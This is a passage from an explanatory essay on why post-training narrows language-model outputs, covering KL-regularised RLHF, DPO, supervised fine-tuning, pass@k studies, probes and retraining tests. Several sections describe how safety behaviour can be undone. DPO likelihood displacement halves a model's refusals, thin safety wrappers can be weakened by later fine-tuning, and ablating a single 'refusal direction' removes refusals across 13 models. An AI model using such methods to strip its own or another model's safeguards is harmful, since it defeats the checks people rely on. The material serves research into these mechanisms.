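*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives $r = \beta \ln Z + \beta \ln(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If one puts this in place of the reward in $J$, the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

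$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. $J$ is therefore largest when $\pi = \pi^{*}$.

Suppose a starting model ends its lost-dog stories in one of three ways: the dog comes home, a kind stranger adopts it, or it dies. The reward model scores the first two endings equally and the third slightly lower, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

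| Ending | Starting probability | Reward | Starting probability × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homecoming | 0.5 | 1 | 11,013 | 0.60 |
| Adoption | 0.3 | 1 | 6,608 | 0.36 |
| Death | 0.2 | 0.8 | 596 | 0.03 |

Before training, a reader of 16 stories had a 97% chance of seeing the dog die at least once. After training, the chance was about 41%, even though the calculation includes no step that identifies or blocks sad endings.

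*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum leaves some probability for every answer the starting model could give. That conclusion holds only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. If $\beta$ were 0.001 in the dog example, the sad ending would have a probability below $10^{-87}$, so it would never appear in practice.

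### Why common settings favour a single answer

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) asked what a perfectly trained model would do under the settings developers commonly use. They found two situations in which one answer dominates.

One way the training objective alone can narrow a model's responses is through a weak penalty combined with unequal rewards. If two answers were equally likely at the start, a reward gap of 0.1 with a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.001$, reportedly a common value, makes the better-scoring answer $e^{100}$ (about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$) times as likely as the other. A reward model rarely gives two stories the same score, so the top-scoring story gets nearly all the probability even when the difference in score is meaningless.

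The other situation is common in mathematics and programming, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0. Because any two correct answers earn the same reward, their relative odds stay where the starting model put them, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the starting model used one correct method 19 times as often as another, the ideal trained model does too. Training therefore removes the wrong answers, but the dominance of one correct method dates from before this stage.

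A rare answer becomes as likely as a common one only if its reward is higher by $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities, common to rare. In the dog example, the death would need a reward of $1 + 0.1 \ln(0.5/0.2)$, or about 1.09, to become as likely as the homecoming. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this condition in a small simulation with two good answers. It predicted that the model would switch from preferring the common answer to preferring the better-scoring one at $\beta \approx 0.132$, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

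GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the target distribution, which often has only one high peak. A popular explanation is that it comes from the penalty in $J$, a *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the new model's answers. Textbooks call this divergence "mode seeking" because a model trained with it is supposed to settle on one peak of the target. The *forward* KL divergence averages over the target's answers and has a reputation for covering every peak. GX-Chen and colleagues show that these reputations come from models too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match the target under either divergence. Replacing the reverse penalty with a forward one also does not change the odds between equally rewarded answers.

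### Where real training departs from the optimum

The formula describes the result of perfect training, but real training can narrow a model's responses further. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. The optimal model would write the two numbers in the same ratio as the starting model. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the trained model ended up writing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model had favoured. This is more narrowing than the formula predicts, unless the starting model almost never wrote the other number.

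Training the model on its own samples probably contributes, because a number it writes more often receives more reward and becomes more common still. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only counteracts it.

Training can also stop far short of the optimum. Karouzos and colleagues report that the reinforcement-learning stage for the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 used no KL penalty. With $\beta$ at zero, an ideally trained model would give only top-scoring answers, yet this stage changed average semantic diversity very little. The amount of narrowing depends on how long and how hard developers train, as well as on the objective.

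### Raters' preference for familiar text

In the formula, small differences in reward cause large differences in probability, so it matters where those differences come from. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace some of them to *typicality bias*, a tendency of raters to prefer text that is familiar and predictable. They cite psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed statements to be truer. They model the reward as:

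$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

The first term is the answer's real usefulness. The second uses its probability under the base model as a measure of how typical it is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The last term is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives:

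$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, training raises each starting probability to the power $\gamma$ and rescales. When $\gamma$ is above 1, this makes the answer the base model already wrote most often even more likely. For example, if $\gamma$ were 2 and the three dog endings were equally useful, their probabilities would go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

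A simple bonus has a similar effect. If raters in the original example gave the homecoming an extra 0.1 because it is the most familiar ending, the final probabilities would be about 0.81 for the homecoming, 0.18 for the adoption and 0.02 for the death. The chance that the dog dies in at least one of 16 stories would be about 23%, down from 97% before training.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer with the higher average log-probability per token under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Going from one standard deviation below the average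 difference in log-probability to one above it raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. In all 28,283 pairs, with a statistical correction for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

They then checked four more preference datasets with five base models. The models also gave the preferred answer a higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These datasets mostly lack separate correctness ratings, so the check cannot rule out that the preferred answers were simply better. One of the four uses ratings from GPT-4, so it is poor evidence about human psychology.

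The HelpSteer result is stronger, but correctness is only one part of quality. Clear, well-organised writing may be both more probable under a base model and more helpful, which would appear in the regression as typicality bias.

The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula for $\gamma$, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, a per-token $\alpha$ of 0.57 corresponds to 0.0057 for the whole answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $\gamma$ is then about 1.06, which is much less sharpening than the 6.7 obtained by using 0.57. The data support a bias towards typical text, but they do not show that it is strong enough to be the main cause of collapse.

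Measurements of Tülu 3 suggest that much of the narrowing has a cause other than preference training. On a poem-continuation task, semantic diversity was 45.4% in the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore occurred before the model was trained on any preference comparisons.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose *Verbalized Sampling*, a prompt that requests several answers at once with a probability for each, such as five stories about a lost dog. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to each request, so a request for one story gets a typical story, while a request for a distribution should get something that resembles the range of stories in the pretraining data. Their proof assumes that the model has collapsed completely, so that it gives one fixed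 reply to each prompt, and that the probabilities it states are reasonable.

On the poem task, the finished DPO model's diversity was about 30% with this prompt, which is 66.8% of the base model's level. With an ordinary request for one continuation, it was 23.8% of the base model's level. Across poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary prompting. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, whose output quality sometimes fell.

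Verbalized Sampling also helped on other tasks. When asked to name a US state, models tended to repeat California and Texas. With Verbalized Sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the 50 states, averaged over ten trials, came close to the states' frequencies in a public pretraining dataset. Simulated conversations about giving to charity produced donations closer to those of real people. Zhang and colleagues also had models write mathematics problems to train smaller models on. The smaller models' average accuracy was 32.8% without this training, 30.6% after training on problems written one at a time, and 36.1% after training on problems from Verbalized Sampling.

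Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list, since a model with its previous answers in context can avoid repeating them. Human raters scored how much pairs of jokes differed at 1.83 out of 4 for ordinary prompting, 2.93 for a request for five jokes, and 3.01 for a request for five jokes with their probabilities. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order.

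An independent comparison found no clear advantage to asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested questions with many valid answers and measured what share of those answers each prompt produced. With up to 100 answers, a plain request for all answers covered 92% of them with Llama 8B and 93% with GPT-4o, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89% and 78%, respectively. This does not contradict the poem result, because listing facts is different from writing poems, but it weakens the claim that stated probabilities are the main reason the method works.

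Like other successes with a changed prompt, the recovered variety is evidence that fine-tuning did not remove the model's ability to give varied responses. Fine-tuning may instead have made those responses less likely, or blocked them only when the request is an ordinary one, and the result is consistent with both explanations.

### Supervised fine-tuning copies its sources

Supervised fine-tuning involves no reward, and its loss is lowest when the model's answers have the same distribution as the example answers. If 98% of the example stories end with a homecoming, the model with the lowest loss writes a homecoming 98% of the time. It gives zero probability to an ending that never occurs in the examples, whereas the RLHF optimum always leaves that ending some probability. Real networks never assign exactly zero, and they also generalise from other prompts, so the missing ending usually keeps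 a small probability.

The narrowing at this stage therefore depends on how varied the examples are. This fits the large early loss of variety in the Think line of Olmo 3, which learned from only two other models. Narrowing also occurs when each prompt has only one example answer, because a model that fits the examples perfectly repeats that answer even when others are just as good. *PRISM* (2026) notes this in its review of recent work on reasoning and programming, and adds that more solutions per problem do not help enough if training still concentrates on one of them.

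Supervised fine-tuning also minimises a forward KL divergence, which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to any example. Lambert illustrates the effect with a distribution that has an old peak and a new one. Supervised fine-tuning stretches the distribution to cover the new examples, which takes probability away from the old peak. Reinforcement learning only has to move some of the model's own answers towards higher reward, so it can leave the old peak alone. This picture is simplified, but it suggests why supervised fine-tuning can make a model lose abilities that its examples don't involve.

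### DPO can make both answers less likely

DPO's loss for a pair of answers depends only on the difference between $\ln \pi(y^{+} \mid x)$, for the preferred answer, and $\ln \pi(y^{-} \mid x)$, for the rejected one. Training can widen this difference by raising the preferred answer's log-probability, or by lowering both log-probabilities as long as the rejected answer's falls further.

Suppose that every comparison in the DPO data pairs a homecoming with an adoption, and the homecoming is preferred. If the probability of a homecoming falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and that of an adoption falls from 0.3 to 0.003, the odds of a homecoming over an adoption rise from under 2 to 1 to more than 80 to 1, and the loss falls sharply. But the probability of the dog's death, which appears in none of the comparisons, rises from 0.2 to about 0.75. In theory DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, but it reaches that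 optimum only if the comparisons constrain every answer, and real datasets compare just a few.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. They demonstrated it using one-word answers to prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement. They briefly trained each model on the preferred word with supervised fine-tuning, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

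They explain this by the geometry of the token vectors. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its current activations with that token's vector. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes the activations in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Because the two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels much of what they share, and the remaining difference can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

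For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement. Let $H^{+}$ be the sum of the model's final activations over the positions of the preferred answer, and $H^{-}$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is:

$$H^{+} \cdot H^{-} - \lVert H^{+} \rVert^{2}$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and such pairs cause more displacement.

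The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on comparisons meant to make it refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on unsafe test requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the training pairs with the highest scores prevented this and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss.

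Displacement makes it harder to infer a training goal from a missing answer. Training can make an answer rare even if it was preferred in every comparison, and can make answers common that were never compared at all.

### Changing the reward to preserve variety

If the objective causes the collapse, changing the objective should reduce it. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers, the one most likely under the starting model becomes the anchor $z$, and each good answer $y$ gets a new reward:

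$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Good answers that were rarer at the start get a larger reward. Putting this reward into the RLHF optimum cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all good answers end up equally likely. If the threshold in the dog example were 0.8, the death ending would get a reward of about 1.09, and each ending would have a probability of one third. With a threshold of 1, the death ending would not count as good and would stay rare, so someone still has to decide which answers count as good.

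In the task of writing 1 or 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often and were as accurate as runs with ordinary training. Only the reward differed, which is good evidence that the objective caused the collapse in that task.

The results for open-ended chat are mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests and counted how many functionally distinct answers it gave to each test prompt. The average was 4.01 for the starting model, 3.88 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.62 with the best version of MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. But semantic diversity fell from 0.22 in the starting model to 0.19 after training with either method. In a drug-discovery task, MARA raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, but a broader measure of structural variety did not improve.

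*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes another change, dividing each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. Rare answers then earn more when they appear, which offsets the advantage common answers get from appearing often. Without a KL penalty, the ideal result is a model that gives answers in proportion to their reward. For the dog endings, this would mean probabilities of about 0.36, 0.36 and 0.29, whatever their starting values. Adding the penalty back moves the result towards the starting model, but the penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

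### The same probabilities from different mechanisms

Reweighting alone can explain why an assistant's dog stories nearly always end happily, without any part of the network inhibiting sad endings. A small difference in reward or a narrow set of examples is enough to produce this effect. An answer's rarity is therefore poor evidence that the network blocks it, even if the base model gave that answer often.

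But the optimum specifies only probabilities, and different networks can produce the same ones. For example, two networks could both reduce the probability of the dog's death from 0.2 to 0.03. In one, training has made many small changes that favour cheerful developments throughout the story. The other still prepares sad endings as before, but a separate signal detects them and lowers their probability. Samples from the two networks would look identical and get the same diversity scores. A third network could reach the same figure by using a more cheerful narrator.

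The formula also treats each prompt separately. It gives the best probabilities for the training prompts, but how a network responds to new prompts depends on the mechanism it learned. A network that learned to block sad endings might still write them when a user writes in another language, while one that learned to write as a cheerful narrator might also write obituaries differently. To tell these mechanisms apart, researchers have to change the prompt or intervene in the activations, as they have done with directions linked to refusal.

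## Testing whether a missing response is still available

Some missing responses come back after a few more samples, while others return only after more training. Researchers can sample the model as it is, change the prompt, look for the response in the activations, or briefly retrain the model. A response that returns after a light intervention was easy to recover. Failure to recover it this way is only weak evidence that it was removed, because a heavier intervention may still work.

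### Drawing more samples

Mathematics and programming suit this test because a program can pick out a correct answer among hundreds. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. When researchers draw $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are correct, they estimate its pass@k as:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the proportion of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one.

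Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large $k$. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and training raises this to 90% on one problem but cuts it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not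 add new ones.

A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so the researchers also read the model's reasoning. On 25 school mathematics problems, the base model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of its attempts, but for 24 of those problems, at least one attempt contained a valid solution.

They also tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions by measuring the solutions' *perplexity* under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when a model gives the text's tokens high probability. The solutions had low perplexity, similar to that of the base model's own more typical answers. This evidence is thin, since it comes from two competition problems. An average over tokens can also hide a crucial step that the base model would be very unlikely to write. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single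 token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

Some of the crossings between these curves may be due to sampling error. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-tested nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, on a pool of 1,000 problems. Those four all fell behind their base models at between 25 and 74 attempts, but for three of them the loss was within sampling error. The fourth model's loss narrowly exceeded sampling error, but not after a correction for the number of comparisons. A test of this size can easily miss a loss of one or two percentage points, so these results don't rule out real losses.

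Limits on answer length also distort the comparison, because unfinished answers count as wrong and base models often write longer answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one small base model hit the limit in 30.6% of attempts and its trained version, DeepScaleR, in 12.2%. DeepScaleR scored higher than the base model at every $k$ tested with that limit, but clearly lower at large $k$ when the limit was 32,000 tokens.

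Yang then tested four models at the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters outperformed their base model at first but clearly fell behind it later. The two with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. The crossover therefore occurs in some models but isn't a general result of RLVR.

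### Whether longer reinforcement learning adds abilities

One of the two smaller models was ProRL, whose developers argue that reinforcement learning adds abilities if it runs long enough. In Yang's test, ProRL scored 11.4 percentage points higher than its base model with one attempt per problem, but 2.1 points lower with 128 attempts. That loss is the net result of 33 problems that only the base model solved and about 11 that only ProRL solved. Those 11 may reflect new abilities, though the base model might have solved some of them with more attempts.

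Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* by tracking individual problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. Some test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

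Chen and colleagues attribute the loss in pass@256 to training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can't improve pass@256 but still concentrates the model's answers. When they updated the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

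It is unclear whether these gains are new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 77% chance of failing all of 256 attempts. When all eight answers to a problem are wrong, the training can only make those wrong answers less likely. The model may have been able to produce the later correct answer all along, with a very low probability.

Many common training methods learn nothing from such problems. They score each answer by how far its reward lies above or below the average for its group:

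$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every reward is zero, every $A_i$ is zero and the problem has no effect on training.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they picked about 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The training extended what the models could solve, but the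 gain may have come from the teacher's solutions rather than from reinforcement learning.

Other comparisons suggest that new abilities come from outside solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning performed well above its base model at every number of attempts. Yang trained one small base model in two ways and tested the results on 3,000 problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hard ones. The version trained on written solutions solved 24 more problems than the base model. Four versions trained by reinforcement learning solved 10 to 17 fewer than the base model, although each of those gaps at 4,096 attempts was within the margin of error.

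Ordinary RLVR seems mostly to make existing solutions more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested this directly on 29 school mathematics problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. But the study also found that sustained training improved reasoning modestly and formatting much more.

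### Changing the prompt

A prompt rarely specifies a task completely. "Write a short story about a lost dog" could be a request for a bedtime story or for literary fiction, and a model has to work out which. If $t$ stands for a possible task, one can write the probability of an answer as:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, t)$$

Kotha and colleagues proposed in 2023 that fine-tuning can change $P(t \mid x)$, the task the model infers from the prompt, while leaving its ability to carry out each task largely intact. An ability can then look lost when the model has only stopped using it. For example, an assistant trained on many comforting stories might treat every request for a story as a request for comfort.

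This account, *implicit task inference*, is like character selection, with tasks in place of characters. It predicts that the ability will return when a request calls for the same skill but looks unlike the fine-tuning data. The 2022 random-number result fits this prediction, because text-davinci-002 spread its probability more evenly when it continued a Python program than when it answered a question. The variety that Verbalized Sampling recovers also fits. Neither result proves that the model inferred a different task, because a new prompt can change an answer's probability in other ways.

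When a prompt gives the model more help, success is weaker evidence that the response is still available. If a user writes a bleak story up to the final paragraph and the model lets the dog die, this shows that the model can continue a sad story, but it may never begin one itself. For the same reason, failure despite a lot of help is informative, and Yang found an example of this.

Yang examined the problems that a base model sometimes solved and its trained version never did. Training affected two competition problems very differently. The base model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one 105 times and the other never. On the 33 problems that each small model lost, the trained models nearly always finished their answers, and typically more than half of their answers to a problem gave the same wrong result. In about half the cases, that result was already the base model's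 most common mistake.

To test whether a better start would help, Yang gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution by the base model for each of nine problems it kept failing, and had it continue from there. With up to 128 tokens of the solution, ProRL never reached the right answer. It succeeded in 2.3% of attempts with 2,048 tokens and in 17.2% with 4,096, which in many cases was nearly the whole solution. On one geometry problem, a trained model worked out the step that the correct answer depends on, then expressed doubt about it and returned to its usual wrong answer.

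At the optimum of the reward formula, rewarding correct answers makes them more likely on every problem the starting model can solve, so the loss of correct solutions must come from the way real training departs from that optimum. For example, training on other problems may affect the answers, or none of the few answers sampled in training may be correct. Neither more samples nor strong hints recovered most of the lost solutions. But Yang did not retrain the model on them, so they may still be easy to restore.

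### Looking for the response in the activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. It can find an answer that the model computes but doesn't write. Jain and colleagues define a network as having a capability if a linear probe at some layer can recover the correct output, whatever the network itself produces.

The wrapper hypothesis is that fine-tuning often turns an existing computation $f(x)$ into $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is a small add-on. To test this on learned abilities as well as hand-built ones, a second version of the letter-counting experiment used small networks that had learned to count from examples. The old target was the letter a, and the new target was b, which always occurred exactly one more time than a.

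After fine-tuning at one hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count a's and damaged its ability to count b's. Probes could also still read the number of a's from the activations about as well as before fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues chose the neurons by searching for those whose removal most improved counting a's, so they did not identify the wrapper independently. But deleting so few neurons is unlikely to have created a new mechanism for counting a's.

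The design made a wrapper the easy solution, since the network could fit the fine-tuning data by counting the wrong letter and correcting the result. When pretraining had included many examples of counting b, fine-tuning mainly strengthened the existing counter for b instead. The experiments show that wrappers can occur and how to find them, but not how often ordinary post-training produces them.

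Similar work on language models has mostly found that information remains in the activations after fine-tuning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes the distribution of a model's final output and does not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. But a probe can succeed even if the model can't produce the missing response. The model might recognise a sad ending without being able to write a good one, or its activations might contain information that no later layer uses.

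### Partisan knowledge in Llama 3.1

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, argues that RLHF disconnects political partisanship from a model's output without removing it. The study builds on a probe that earlier work had trained on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the model read 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe would rank them correctly about 93% of the time.

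Tam gave the base model and the Instruct model the same 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and scored each one along the probe's direction. Scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the Instruct model. The base model often continued in a partisan voice, while the Instruct model usually described the subject neutrally or listed several perspectives. Tam also trained a sparse autoencoder on the tweets and found five features that responded to recognisable political messages. Some of these features were active in the base model for a few prompts, but none were active in the Instruct model for any of them.

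To test for causal effects, Tam steered the base and Instruct models with individual features on 12 prompts. Adding a feature linked to attacks on President Biden made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still described their aims neutrally. Tam concludes that RLHF stopped the model's internal partisan structure from affecting its text, and cites earlier studies of toxic language and safety training that found a similar pattern.

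The probe is good evidence that the Instruct model still distinguishes the language of the two parties, so training did not erase that knowledge. The evidence that training cut the path from this knowledge to the output is weaker. Tam stresses that steering moved the partisan score equally in both models, but this was guaranteed, because adding $\alpha d$ to the activations changes the score along $v$ by $\alpha\, d \cdot v$ in any model. The earlier work reversed the Instruct model's political stances by steering it along the whole partisan direction, so at least one path to the output still works. The strongest steering along that direction moved the score by 12, compared with about 1.5 for the strongest single political feature, so steering with single features may have been too weak to change the Instruct model's text.

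The models also differed well beyond politics. On a typical prompt, only 28% of the active features were the same in both. Across all the prompts, the Instruct model used 244 distinct features and the base model used 706. A general shift towards formal, balanced writing could have stopped the political features from activating, without any mechanism specific to politics.

Tam's study covers one model and compares it only before and after post-training, so it can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of supervised fine-tuning. Tam did not train a probe on the base model and acknowledges that its scores therefore can't be read as partisan positions. The study also doesn't test how easily retraining would bring back the partisan voice.

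### Brief retraining and a fair control

Jain and colleagues call their retraining test *reverse fine-tuning*. After fine-tuning has made an ability disappear, they train the network on the original task again and record how quickly the ability returns. They compare this with how quickly the ability develops in a control network that had learned the new task but never the original one.

The revival took hundreds or thousands of gradient steps in the counting experiments, although the paper describes it as taking a few. A network that had practised both letters in pretraining recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps. One that had relied on the shortcut needed about 3,000, while the control needed 4,500 and a higher learning rate. The advantage over the control was modest in the case where wrappers were most evident.

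The test on stories uses models closer to ordinary language models. Jain and colleagues pretrained small models to write children's stories with requested features, such as a bad ending or a plot twist. They fine-tuned the models to avoid twists, then retrained them to write twists again. The control model's pretraining data contained no twists. The table shows the share of stories that another language model judged to contain a twist, for the higher of two fine-tuning learning rates.

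| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on filtered stories | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned with filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Control that never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering alone left many twists in place, so the second row is the better test of a missing response. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each comes from about 16 stories, so a difference of one or two stories means little. The training loss is stronger evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

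Quick learning during retraining is evidence of a surviving ability only if a similar model without that ability learns more slowly. The control had no old ability to revive, but after 3,000 steps it wrote twists as often as the other models. It could already write coherent stories and follow instructions, so it had little left to learn. A large language model has much more of this general skill and might learn an entirely new response from a short course of training.

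Large models rarely have a control model trained without the relevant data, because making one would mean repeating the pretraining. A partial substitute is to retrain the model on examples that don't contain the missing response. Sheikh, for example, restored a model's mathematical ability by training it on chat answers.

The quick return of a missing response fits the *superficial alignment hypothesis* from 2023, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Formatting plays a large role in short reinforcement learning, which supports part of this idea. But the hypothesis is too strong for current post-training, which can use far more data and computation and can teach a model solutions that the base model did not find in hundreds of attempts.

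Quick revival is also a safety concern. If safety training adds only a thin wrapper, later fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Jain and colleagues warn that even training on a task that seems unrelated to safety could have this effect.

### When the ability is absent or damaged

The control model for the story task had never learned to write twists, because Jain and colleagues left them out of its pretraining data. Before retraining, the judge still counted about one in eight of its stories as having a twist, either because the model produced some by chance or because the judge made mistakes. Filtering the data made twists much slower to learn, but not impossible. A developer who wants a response to stay missing would therefore also have to consider what later training could teach.

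Fine-tuning can also damage an ability. In the counting experiments, fine-tuning at one tenth of the pretraining learning rate did more harm than fine-tuning at one hundredth of it. At the higher rate, probes recovered the old count less accurately in networks that had little practice with the new letter. The higher rate could also change which letters the hand-built network attended to, but only when the data offered no shortcut. These networks had to build a new counter, which altered the old one.

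Average scores can hide this kind of damage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the number of problems that the base model solved and the trained model lost, alongside the final score. These losses matter most for problems that a model solves only occasionally, because repeated attempts or a search over many answers would have helped with them. To show that training removed the ability to solve these problems, a researcher would also have to show that retraining the model on them takes about as long as teaching them to a comparable model that could never solve them.

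## Looking inside the model for a signal that blocks responses

Refusal is the strongest case for the suppression account. An assistant that declines to write a defamatory article can still write articles, and its refusals are usually easy to recognise from their wording. Researchers can therefore compare its activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers. If a separate signal blocks the refused answers, removing it should make the model give them while leaving the rest of its behaviour much the same.

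### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported almost exactly this result. In each of 13 open chat models, from five families and with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction that separates the average activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which the models normally refused. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous".

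The models otherwise changed little, as expected if responses were being suppressed. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than 1% on average, although two models lost more on some tests. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, on which all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 percentage points. Preliminary checks found no change in the models' chat personality.

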